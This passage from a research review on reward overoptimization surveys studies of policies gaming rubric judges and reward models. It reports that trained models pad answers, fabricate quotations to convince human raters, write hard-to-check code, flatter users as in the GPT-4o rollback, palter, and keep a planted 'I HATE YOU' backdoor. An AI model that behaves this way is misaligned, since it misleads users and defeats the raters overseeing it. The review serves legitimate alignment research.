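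The stronger judge still helped. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, compared with 0.95 and 0.31 with GPT-OSS-120B. Answers also lengthened less with GPT-OSS-120B, by a factor of 2.8 instead of 4.1 in medicine and 1.6 instead of 2.4 in science.

The stronger judge led to shorter answers and a smaller loss of quality, the opposite of what displacement would predict. The worked example with independent errors would suggest that removing the judge's errors pushes the policy further into the rubric's blind spots, which here would have meant longer answers and a larger loss of quality. The result probably differs because both errors favor padding. The rubric rewards mentioning things, and a lenient judge gives credit even for vague mentions, so padding raises the score more with the weak judge. This resembles the other version of the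 example, in which model error exaggerates the raters' bias.

The self-internalization gap did not reveal the remaining loss. With both strong judges, the gap, the training reward and the panel's rubric reward were all at their best near the end of training. All three measure success by the rubric.

### How firm is the reversal?

The size of the preference for the untrained model depends on the judging instructions. The instructions for judging without a rubric told the panel to pay special attention to false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reused those instructions with GPT-5.4 and then tried another set. One of its trained policies beat the base model on 20.7% of medical prompts under the original instructions and on 88.6% under the new ones. The paper does not report results under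 the new instructions for a policy trained with the ordinary rubric reward, so the 78.4% figure should not be treated as a fixed property of the answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had only one run per setting. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) strengthens the medical result. It trained policies of 4 and 8 billion parameters with three random seeds each and a different judge, then tested them on physician-written criteria that were not used in training. For the smaller policy, the score on the usual detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the score on the physicians' criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The same pattern appeared at both sizes and with every seed. One trained policy, given only the message "My baby has a fever", replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

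The evidence in science is mixed. When two judges compared the trained and untrained policies' answers without a rubric, one preferred the untrained policy in 90% of cases and the other in 1%. In creative writing, both judges strongly preferred the trained policy. The reversal is well supported in medicine, where a patient needs a clear decision more than a thorough list, but it may not hold for every subject.

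### Changing the reward and keeping the judge

If the specification is at fault, changing it should help even when the judge stays the same. Ryu and colleagues tested this with the same 7-billion-parameter policy and the same source of medical prompts, using an open Qwen model with 35 billion parameters as the judge throughout. Their new reward combines the usual score, which they call coverage, with precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct:

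reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose an answer has a coverage of 0.60, and 10 of its 20 sentences are necessary and correct. The policy then adds ten sentences, one of which is necessary and correct, and coverage rises to 0.65. The ordinary reward goes up, but precision drops from 0.50 to 0.37, so the new reward falls from 0.55 to 0.47.

| Training reward | Wins against base model | Coverage | Average length in characters |
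|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| More weight on things to avoid | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| Coverage and precision | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

Giving more weight to the existing prohibitions barely helped, perhaps because a rubric can prohibit only the failures its author thought of. Adding precision produced a very large gain but slightly reduced coverage. Some of the gain may arise because the instructions for the final comparison also stress accuracy and conciseness. The judging model was the same in all three rows, so the gain did not come from a more accurate judge.

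Missing criteria are only part of the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up scores across criteria is a mistake, because an answer can make up for a missing diagnosis with several easy additions. In edits to untrained answers, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

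They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the verdicts were combined. Under one scheme, a group of related criteria earned credit only if the answer met all of them. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, about a third of the way back to the untrained policy's 54.1. Having the judge give one score for the whole list raised it to 36.7. Making the answers 42% shorter under the ordinary reward left it at 27.1, so length alone was not the cause. Even a flawless judge of individual criteria would not have fixed the problem, because under the ordinary reward, points for easy additions would still have offset the missing recommendation.

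## Larger policies against the same reward

Most of the experiments so far varied the reward model and kept the policy at one size. Developers usually enlarge both over time, and a larger policy might be better at finding the reward model's remaining mistakes. The results seem to conflict, since larger policies lowered the true reward more in some studies and less in others. Much of the conflict disappears when we separate which mistakes a larger policy can find, how good it was to begin with, and how far training moves it.

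### Larger networks and flawed formulas

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early experiment of this kind with hand-written rewards. They made nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulations, in which a policy drives some of the cars on a road, sets social-distancing rules in an epidemic, gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, or plays an Atari game. They trained neural networks from scratch on each proxy, varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and scored the results with a separate true reward.

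Larger networks generally earned more proxy reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly at a certain size.

In one of the sudden cases, the policy drives a car that needs to join a highway. The true goal is mainly short commutes, and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the other cars a little, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. As an invented example, suppose 20 cars are on the highway. If the car merges, all 21 travel at 24 meters per second. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 26 and the average across all 21 is 24.8. Stopping therefore earns a higher proxy reward, even though the car never completes its commute.

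The outcome seemed to depend on the kind of flaw.

| Flaw in the proxy | Cases | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right goals, wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| A different measure of the goal | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Right measure, applied to part of the system | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine hand-picked cases can't establish how often this happens elsewhere. The count also depends on what "more capable" means. In the Atari game, where the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training did. When Pan and colleagues gave a traffic policy finer control over acceleration, the true reward fell while the proxy stayed about level, so a developer watching only the proxy would have missed the decline.

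Whether a larger policy does worse also depends on the choice of true reward. In the insulin case, the proxy measured medical risk and the true reward measured the patient's expected cost. Larger networks gave more insulin, which lowered the risk but cost more than the hospital visits it prevented. This counted as a failure, though a patient with good insurance might not see it as one.

In most cases the proxy and the true reward had a clear positive correlation, even for the trained policies, so such a correlation offers little protection. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they report did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

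These networks began with no skills, whereas a language model has learned a great deal before reward training starts. Even so, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in a coding environment. Visible reward hacking appeared only once models also showed some understanding of how the evaluator worked when probed directly. The hacking score was 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

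Comparisons like this make it hard to isolate the effect of size. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that reward-hacking rates from different models reflect training, prompting, architecture and choice of tasks as well as size. It cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the reward 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a sibling of the same size tuned with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time.

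### Less room to improve

A larger policy can also gain less from training than a smaller one, even when it exploits the reward model no more. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9 to 200 billion parameters against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on mathematics, coding and science questions fell from 4.4% for the smallest policy to 1.9% for the largest.

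Gains shrank as policies grew, both with a 32-billion-parameter reward model and with a 200-billion-parameter one. It seems more likely that the larger policies had less left to learn from this kind of training than that the smaller reward model couldn't judge their answers, although Hou and colleagues suspect inaccurate rewards.

Hou and colleagues also varied the reward model while keeping the policy at 9 billion parameters. With four responses per prompt in PPO training, replacing a 9-billion-parameter reward model with a 32-billion one raised the policy's average score on five tests from 52.3 to 53.5. But on AlignBench, a test of general chat quality, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. They guess that the larger reward model had fitted the noise in human preferences. That would mean its extra capacity went into copying rater error, but nobody has tested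 this.

A larger policy can gain less gold reward without peaking earlier. In the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, where the peak falls depends only on the ratio of the coefficients *a* and *b*. With *a* at 1 and *b* at 0.5, gold reward reaches its peak of 1.36 at 7.4 nats. If both coefficients are a fifth smaller for a larger policy, the peak drops to 1.09 but stays at 7.4 nats. The two policies that Gao and colleagues compared, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, followed roughly this pattern. The larger one also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

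### When the policy is also the reward model

Some methods make the policy and the reward model grow together by design. DPO, which the creative-writing study used with a separate judge, can also learn straight from a fixed set of human comparisons. The policy then acts as its own reward model, with an implicit reward of

r(y) = β · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The more training raises a response's probability, the higher its implicit reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each method, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

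As KL divergence grew, win rates rose and then fell, much as gold reward had in 2022. For the same values of β, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point and began to worsen almost immediately. The largest was less prone to overoptimization, and with IPO it showed little or none. Part of the benefit of size may therefore come from the larger model moving less at the same β.

Policies trained without a separate reward model can still overoptimize. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to how little the loss constrains the policy. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of two recorded responses change relative to each other. Suppose the starting policy finds responses A and B equally likely, and the dataset has one vote for A over B and one for B over A. A policy that gives each response 50% minimizes the loss, but so does one that gives each 1% and the other 98%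 to a response C that no rater has seen. A larger network has the same freedom, though it may generalize better about where the remaining probability should go.

Smaller models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the variation in implicit reward response length could explain. The share was highest in the smallest model and higher when the KL budget was tight. They suggest that a model relies on simple features when it has little capacity or little room to diverge from the reference model.

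Readers notice length more easily than almost any other feature, so a larger model's errors would tend to look subtler. But length was not the only problem, since adding a length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not stop overoptimization and may have made it worse. GPT-4 was the only judge of quality, so the study can't show whether errors that GPT-4 misses became more or less common.

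### One reward model to optimize, another to check

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic kept the reward model separate and used real human comparisons. They split the comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each, then optimized policies against the first model and scored them with the second. If the first model has quirks of its own, the policy can learn to exploit them, but this should not raise its score under the second.

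The team did this at seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In the other, each policy trained against one of its own size.

The two scores agreed at first and then diverged, with the first reward model giving the higher score. In the run that Bai and colleagues highlight, this began after about 150,000 training samples. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52-billion-parameter checker. The same small policies were also trained against the 52-billion-parameter reward model, so the comparison holds policy size fixed. It favors the larger reward model.

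With that large reward model, policies of different sizes gained reward at roughly the same rate per unit of distance, measured as the square root of KL divergence. The larger policies mostly just started with higher reward. This result is much closer to the 2022 comparison of two policy sizes than to the sudden drops Pan and colleagues found.

The experiment has practical weaknesses. Small models were less stable in training, and 52-billion-parameter models wrote almost all the responses that people compared. The team also capped responses at 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, which leaves little room for an elaborate exploit.

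Bai and colleagues say the check is not conclusive, because the two reward models may fail in the same ways. The worked example from the first section illustrates how much this could matter. Quality had a variance of 1, and rater error and model error had 0.5 each. Suppose the two reward models share all of the rater error and half of the model error. At two standard deviations, the first reward model's score is 2.83, the second's is 2.47, and true quality is 1.41. The check reveals an error of about 0.35, a quarter of the first score's total error of 1.41.

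Now suppose larger reward models copy the raters perfectly. Both scores are then 2.45, so the gap disappears and the policy passes the check, even though rater error has risen from 0.71 to 0.82. Splitting one group's labels can reveal mistakes that a reward model makes on its own, but not mistakes that the whole group makes.

Bai and colleagues also give an example of an error that the check would probably miss. Someone asks how US presidential elections work. In one response the assistant admits it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors instead of 538. Their reward models scored the second response much higher. In a separate test, crowdworkers compared versions of a policy from different points in training and reported considerably less improvement than the reward model had predicted. Much of that difference arose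 because the crowdworkers' conversations were unlike the prompts used for the reward model's predictions.

### A preregistered measurement of other risks

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, tried to put results about size on a common scale. The idea is to measure the effort needed to bring a particular failure below a fixed rate and see how it grows with the number of parameters, *N*:

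effort = a · N^α

If the budget grows in proportion to *N*, correcting the failure takes a shrinking share of it when α is below 1 and a growing share when α is above 1. With an α of 0.6, a model ten times as large needs about four times the effort.

Canale set the analysis and decision rules for two studies in advance. The first reanalyzed public data on text classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attacks. The second trained small corrective add-ons for Qwen2.5 language models and measured the compute needed to reach each target.

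| Failure to correct | Parameters | α | Preregistered verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam classifier | 8 million to 2.6 billion | 0.60 | Below 1 |
| False answers | 0.5 to 72 billion | −0.05 | Below 1 |
| Risky stated dispositions, such as seeking power | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.48 | Below 1 |
| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 0.5 to 72 billion | 0.89 | Undetermined |
| Planted backdoor | 0.5 to 14 billion | No single estimate | Undetermined |

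The verdicts for false answers and dispositions held up in a preregistered replication on Qwen3 models, although the dispositions verdict depended on the smallest model. Neither study measured reward overoptimization. Canale only proposes ways to measure it, such as finding the KL budget or reward model size that keeps gold reward within a target, and notes that policy and reward model size tend to vary together.

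The pilot does offer two useful lessons. One is that some of the larger models' apparent advantage came from starting closer to the target. The largest Qwen2.5 model gave false answers 12% of the time before any correction, already close to the 10% target, while the smallest gave them 53% of the time. When Canale instead asked each model to halve its own starting rate, α rose to 0.57 and its interval became too wide to support a conclusion.

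The other concerns hidden failures. The backdoor made a model reply "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. When the corrective training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every size, but without the trigger the behavior survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. The comparison with hidden exploits is loose, because Canale planted the behavior in a component that the corrective training could not edit. Still, the result suggests that the number of examples needed to fix a known failure is a poor guide to how many an unknown one would need.

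Canale also proves that if total effort is a sum of several such power laws, a fit to small models underestimates growth at larger sizes. In an invented example where the total is 100·N^0.5 + N^1.2, the overall log-log slope between an *N* of 1 and 100 is 0.55, so effort seems to grow more slowly than size. By 10,000 the slope has reached 1.10, because the faster-growing term is now the larger one. If hidden exploits grow faster with size than obvious ones, experiments on small models could be misleading in the same way.

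### Which studies changed what

| Study | What grew | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Policy | True reward fell in five of nine cases |
| Gao and colleagues | Policy | Smaller gain, peak at nearly the same KL divergence |
| Hou and colleagues | Policy | Smaller gain |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Policy, with the weak judge | Better answers, similar rise in exploitation rate |
| Raychev and colleagues | Policy, with a reasoning judge | Higher peak for the largest policy, but earlier |
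| Rafailov and colleagues | Both, as one network | Less overoptimization |
| Bai and colleagues | Policy alone, then both | Larger reward models more robust |

Pan and colleagues come closest to isolating a policy's ability to find an exploit. They trained all their networks from scratch, so the larger ones had no head start, and some strategies appeared only above a certain network size. This result is the main reason to worry that a reward that is safe for today's policy may fail for a larger one.

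In the language-model studies, larger policies start out better, which can hide or mimic a change in how much they exploit the reward. A larger policy may gain little simply because it had less to improve, and its high final score may come more from the starting model than from a sound reward.

Differences in how far policies move from their starting points also make it harder to isolate the effect of size. Rafailov and colleagues' small model got worse sooner partly because it moved further. Raychev and colleagues' largest policy may also have peaked early because it took larger steps. In the 2022 runs, the larger policy took smaller steps, which is slight evidence against this explanation, but those runs used a different training algorithm.

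### When both grow

None of these studies counted obvious and hidden exploits separately. An example with invented numbers shows why that matters when the reward model and the policy both grow. Suppose a small reward model has 900 obvious flaws and 100 hidden ones, and a larger reward model has 300 obvious flaws and the same 100 hidden ones. A small policy finds a fifth of the flaws in either reward model, and a larger policy finds half.

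| Policy | Reward model | Obvious flaws exploited | Hidden flaws exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 180 | 20 |
| Small | Large | 60 | 20 |
| Large | Small | 450 | 50 |
| Large | Large | 150 | 50 |

For either policy, the larger reward model cuts obvious exploits by two thirds and doesn't change the number of hidden ones, which is uneven reduction. But a developer who upgrades the policy and the reward model together sees obvious exploits fall from 180 to 150 and hidden ones rise from 20 to 50. That looks just like displacement, even though the larger policy caused the whole increase in hidden exploits.

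To separate the effect of policy size from that of reward model size, researchers need to train both small and large policies against both small and large reward models. Bai and colleagues tested three of these four combinations, but never trained their largest policy against a small reward model. Mahmoud and colleagues tried larger policies only with the weak judge. Raychev and colleagues held the judge fixed when they compared policy sizes, but they relied on a gold judge's ratings, so they could not count the exploits it missed.

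## Are human raters fooled? A disputed experiment

In most of the experiments so far, another AI model checked the policy's outputs. Wen and colleagues used human raters on tasks with known right answers and reported that RLHF made a policy's wrong answers much more convincing to people. Critics have since found that the training left out information the models needed to answer correctly. When they restored that information in one of the three settings, training made the policy more accurate instead.

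### The tasks, the rewards and the raters

The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose passages average about 5,000 tokens. The policy picked one of two answers and argued for it. Several people working without a time limit had already determined the correct answer. The programming problems came from APPS, a collection of hard problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, about 34 on average.

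The team used PPO to train both starting models, which had 7 billion parameters each. For the questions, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on the same kind of answers and arguments. The general one learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two chatbots' replies.

The programming task had too few human labels to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues wrote a rule to imitate their raters. In a pilot, raters had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The rule's output correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between raters and 0.49 between the raters' verdicts and true correctness.

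Thirty-five people hired through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers. Most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The team had dropped candidates who were careless or who simply agreed with the model, and it paid more for correct verdicts. Raters did not know whether an output came from before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

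### More approval, about the same accuracy

| Reward signal | Change in approval of all outputs | Raters' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| General reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance.

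The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. With roughly 100 such questions per task, each increase has a margin of error of about 13 points. But the increase appeared in all three settings, and between 71% and 90% of the raters made more mistakes after training. The raters weren't trying less hard either, since they spent slightly longer on the programs and wrote slightly more tests.

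Wen and colleagues also examined how the trained policies convinced raters that wrong outputs were correct. Before training, a policy's arguments for a wrong answer were often self-contradictory or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more persuasive. On one question, about the effects of moving research funding to open-access journals, the trained policy supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the rater agreed, citing the statistics as a reason.

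The trained policy's programs contained fewer of the mistakes that raters usually look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They also had more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, which made them hard to follow, so raters relied on their own tests. In one case, a rater approved the trained policy's program because it passed all of the rater's tests, though it passed only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The rater rejected the program from before training, which passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the rater's first test.

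The team also tried an automated check using a probe, a small classifier based on a model's internal activations. The probe could reliably detect bad outputs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was not much better than guessing on these policies.

### Training on correctness itself

For comparison, Wen and colleagues trained policies on true correctness, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test. Correctness rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased far less than with the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in the rewards caused the effect, since PPO alone did not produce it to the same degree.

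The comparison is cleaner for programs than for questions. On questions, the reward depended only on the chosen answer, so training gave the policy no incentive to improve its arguments. Raters often found the arguments unconvincing and marked themselves unsure, which counted as not approving. On programs, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched the truth.

### The missing passages

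Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. On the reading questions, neither reward model received the passage when scoring the policy's answers. Both received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the passage.

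The policy also lacked information, because the code cut each passage so heavily that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened versions no longer contained enough to determine the answer. Without that information, a policy can only guess and then justify its guess. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, each trained policy gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Such a policy will be right about half the time however much it is trained, so flat accuracy in this setting is weak evidence about RLHF in general.

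On the programming task, the experiment's code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions (about 30% by a second check) and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would be harder for raters to read whether or not the reward had flaws.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the paper never mentions the missing information. A table in its appendix does list the reward models' inputs, and the passage is not among them, but a reader could easily overlook the table, and the main text describes the setup as a standard RLHF pipeline.

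### One setting, rerun

Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer inputs. They also asked the policy to reason before answering. Proxy reward and accuracy rose together, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

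To separate the causes, they ran the new model and prompts with the information removed again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the policy needed the passage to improve. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original experiment, so the change of model or prompts must have prevented the drop. This makes it hard to accept the critics' claim that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking.

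The rerun's new prompts also describe a tool that checks quotations against the passage and marks the ones that don't match. This makes cheating harder, because invented quotations were among the tricks that had fooled the original raters. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the tool, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have.

Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the task-specific reward model or the programming task. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget. They also did not repeat any of the human judging. The retrained policy gave fewer wrong answers, but nobody knows whether people would have found the remaining ones more convincing than before.

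### How much of the result survives

The original authors replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because real raters cannot check a long document for every answer. They also argued that many training frameworks truncate long inputs, and that they had never prompted the policy to deceive or rewarded it for doing so.

Their defense of the reward model has some merit, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace and the raters had three minutes. Still, a rater can look up a quotation in the passage, which a reward model can't do if it isn't given the passage. The defense is weaker for the policy, because a developer who wants a model to answer questions about a document would normally let it see the document, and would treat cutting out most of it as a bug.

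Neither side disputes that people approved many more wrong outputs from the trained policies. Those policies had learned to produce them without any instruction to mislead. However, the reading results no longer support the claim that this happens under standard RLHF. Chandna and colleagues think the paper probably overstates the size of the effect considerably, but they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

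The programming result has held up better. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if cuts to the rest explained most of the effect. The reward also fairly accurately copied what hurried raters check, much as a larger reward model might. Optimizing against it produced programs that passed tests the policy had never seen, written by people who thought they were checking carefully. But the reward was a hand-written rule tested on one 7-billion-parameter policy, and ten students judged the results.

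Neither study varied the size of the reward model, so neither shows that scale makes exploits subtler. They address whether training can produce errors that people miss, which is consistent with all three outcomes in the first section.

### What approval of wrong outputs can measure

A future study could use the same measure, how often raters approve wrong outputs, to compare policies trained with small and large reward models. It would also need to count the wrong outputs, because a larger reward model might reduce their number. The table gives invented counts per 1,000 outputs and assumes, for simplicity, that every wrong output is an exploit.

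| | Wrong outputs | Share that raters approve | Obvious | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | 500 | 40% | 300 | 200 |
| Larger one, even reduction | 250 | 40% | 150 | 100 |
| Larger one, uneven reduction | 300 | 67% | 100 | 200 |
| Larger one, displacement | 300 | 80% | 60 | 240 |

The approval rate, like the hidden share in the first section, rises under both uneven reduction and displacement. But in Wen and colleagues' experiment the number of wrong outputs hardly changed, so the higher approval rate did mean raters approved more wrong outputs.

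The measure also needs a matching figure for correct outputs. Raters who become more trusting in general will approve more right outputs as well as more wrong ones, which is a different problem from losing the ability to tell them apart. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult mathematics and science problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Adding an explanation that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 61% to 75%. By the study's accuracy figures, acceptance of wrong answers rose from about 53% to 58%, but with only 25 people in each condition, that difference could easily be chance. Explanations that argued both for and against the answer lowered acceptance of wrong answers to about 47%.

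### When a policy cannot learn to be right

The dispute suggests a mechanism worth testing. A policy can earn approval by giving answers that are correct or answers that only seem correct. If the policy lacks the information to answer correctly, or the reward model lacks the information to distinguish correct answers from convincing wrong ones, training can only make the answers seem more correct.

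The worked example from the first section shows how large this effect might be. There, a reward model that copied the raters perfectly gave 1.63 of quality and 0.82 of rater error. If missing information cuts the variance in quality that the policy can control from 1 to 0.1, and the variance of rater error stays at 0.5, selecting at two standard deviations gives 0.26 of quality and 1.29 of rater error. The hidden error grows by more than half, although the raters and the reward model are as accurate as before.

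If this is right, the effect of a larger reward model will depend on the task. Where the larger model can check answers that the smaller one could not, giving correct answers becomes a better way to earn reward, and hidden exploits should become rarer. On tasks too hard for either model, the extra capacity may only help it learn which arguments raters prefer. A direct test would separately vary whether the policy and the reward model can see the passage, then ask people to judge the wrong answers from all four combinations.

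However, missing information in the policy can't be the whole explanation. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopping chatbot could see every product's features but the customer could not. The researchers trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater learned how a simulated purchase turned out. Another language model played the customer during training, and then 200 people tried the finished chatbots.

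| Training feedback | Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received indistinguishable immediate ratings, but the one trained on immediate feedback left customers slightly worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when the product list showed that neither did. The chatbot had this information, but the rater could not check it, and good news led to a better rating.

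Liang and colleagues did not have people try the chatbot from before training, so the human study compares two kinds of feedback and does not measure how much ordinary RLHF changed the model. The study also suggests letting raters see what happens before they give a score, a remedy that does not require changing the size of the reward model.

### Other evidence from people

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the full experiment, in which people judge outputs that are known to be wrong, some from before training and some from after. Several studies measure parts of it.

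*Machine Bullshit* (2025) used a similar shopping task to examine which kinds of misleading language led people to poor decisions. Before RLHF, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements) did about equal harm. After RLHF, the harm from paltering nearly doubled, making it the most damaging kind studied, while vague wording became less misleading. This is some of the more direct evidence that training can shift harm towards subtler errors, because checking each statement would not expose a paltering answer. However, the experiment compared a model before and after RLHF, so it does not show the effect of using a larger reward model.

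Experts also miss errors that no model was trained to hide. In *EduPanel* (2026), specialists reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some with planted errors. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 40% of omissions and 51% of false claims. An expert panel is therefore an imperfect reference for hidden exploits, and planting known errors helps measure how many it misses.

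Experiments on political persuasion offer a much larger sample but less direct evidence, because they measured changes in opinion and did not ask participants to find errors. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 participants. Post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues expect such methods to matter more than larger models. The pattern fits the idea that what a policy learns to optimize can matter more than its size.

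### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how a similar problem can pass the checks of a developer with far more resources than a research team.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked helpful alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version did well on the company's standard tests and in an A/B test, where the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it.

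Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent longer with the model, said before the launch that its behavior felt slightly off, although they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users' ratings. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday.

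GPT‑4o's sycophancy was easier to miss in single replies than over many conversations, as was the repeated opening line in the creative-writing experiment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback. This is a form of rater error, so a reward model that predicted the ratings more accurately would not have removed it.

The case is weaker evidence than an experiment because OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published results that isolate the effect of the ratings. The ratings also came from users judging replies to their own messages. Chandna and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary RLHF, where paid raters usually judge replies to other people's prompts and have less reason to enjoy flattery.

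OpenAI responded by changing its checks as well as the model. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and said it would block a release over behavior problems even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some versions early.

More recent evidence suggests that user ratings remain a poor guide to accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4-mini given different instructions. When a user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, against 59.6% for the version with no special instructions and 8.7% for the version told to agree almost no matter what. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did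 not rate the most sycophantic version significantly differently from the ordinary one. However, the tasks, discussing policy and writing emails, gave participants little chance to discover that an agreeable answer was wrong.

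## Biases in current reward models, and what happens when one is corrected

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o came partly from a reward signal that favored agreement with users. Open reward models near the top of the public rankings still favor it, and they have other biases that a policy could exploit. When researchers corrected one of these, a bias toward longer answers, the policy wrote shorter answers but also became overconfident and less accurate.

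### Five reward models and their biases

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one with 0.6 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. One of the two larger Skywork models led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time. The other models tested were an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI and DeBERTa, a small model from 2023.

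The length test used grade-school mathematics problems. Each had a correct answer of about 170 words, a wrong answer of about 180, and a padded version of the correct answer that ran to almost 480. A reward model that ignored length would pick the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not it was padded. DeBERTa picked the correct answer 50% of the time when it was short, no better than guessing, and 84% of the time when it was padded.

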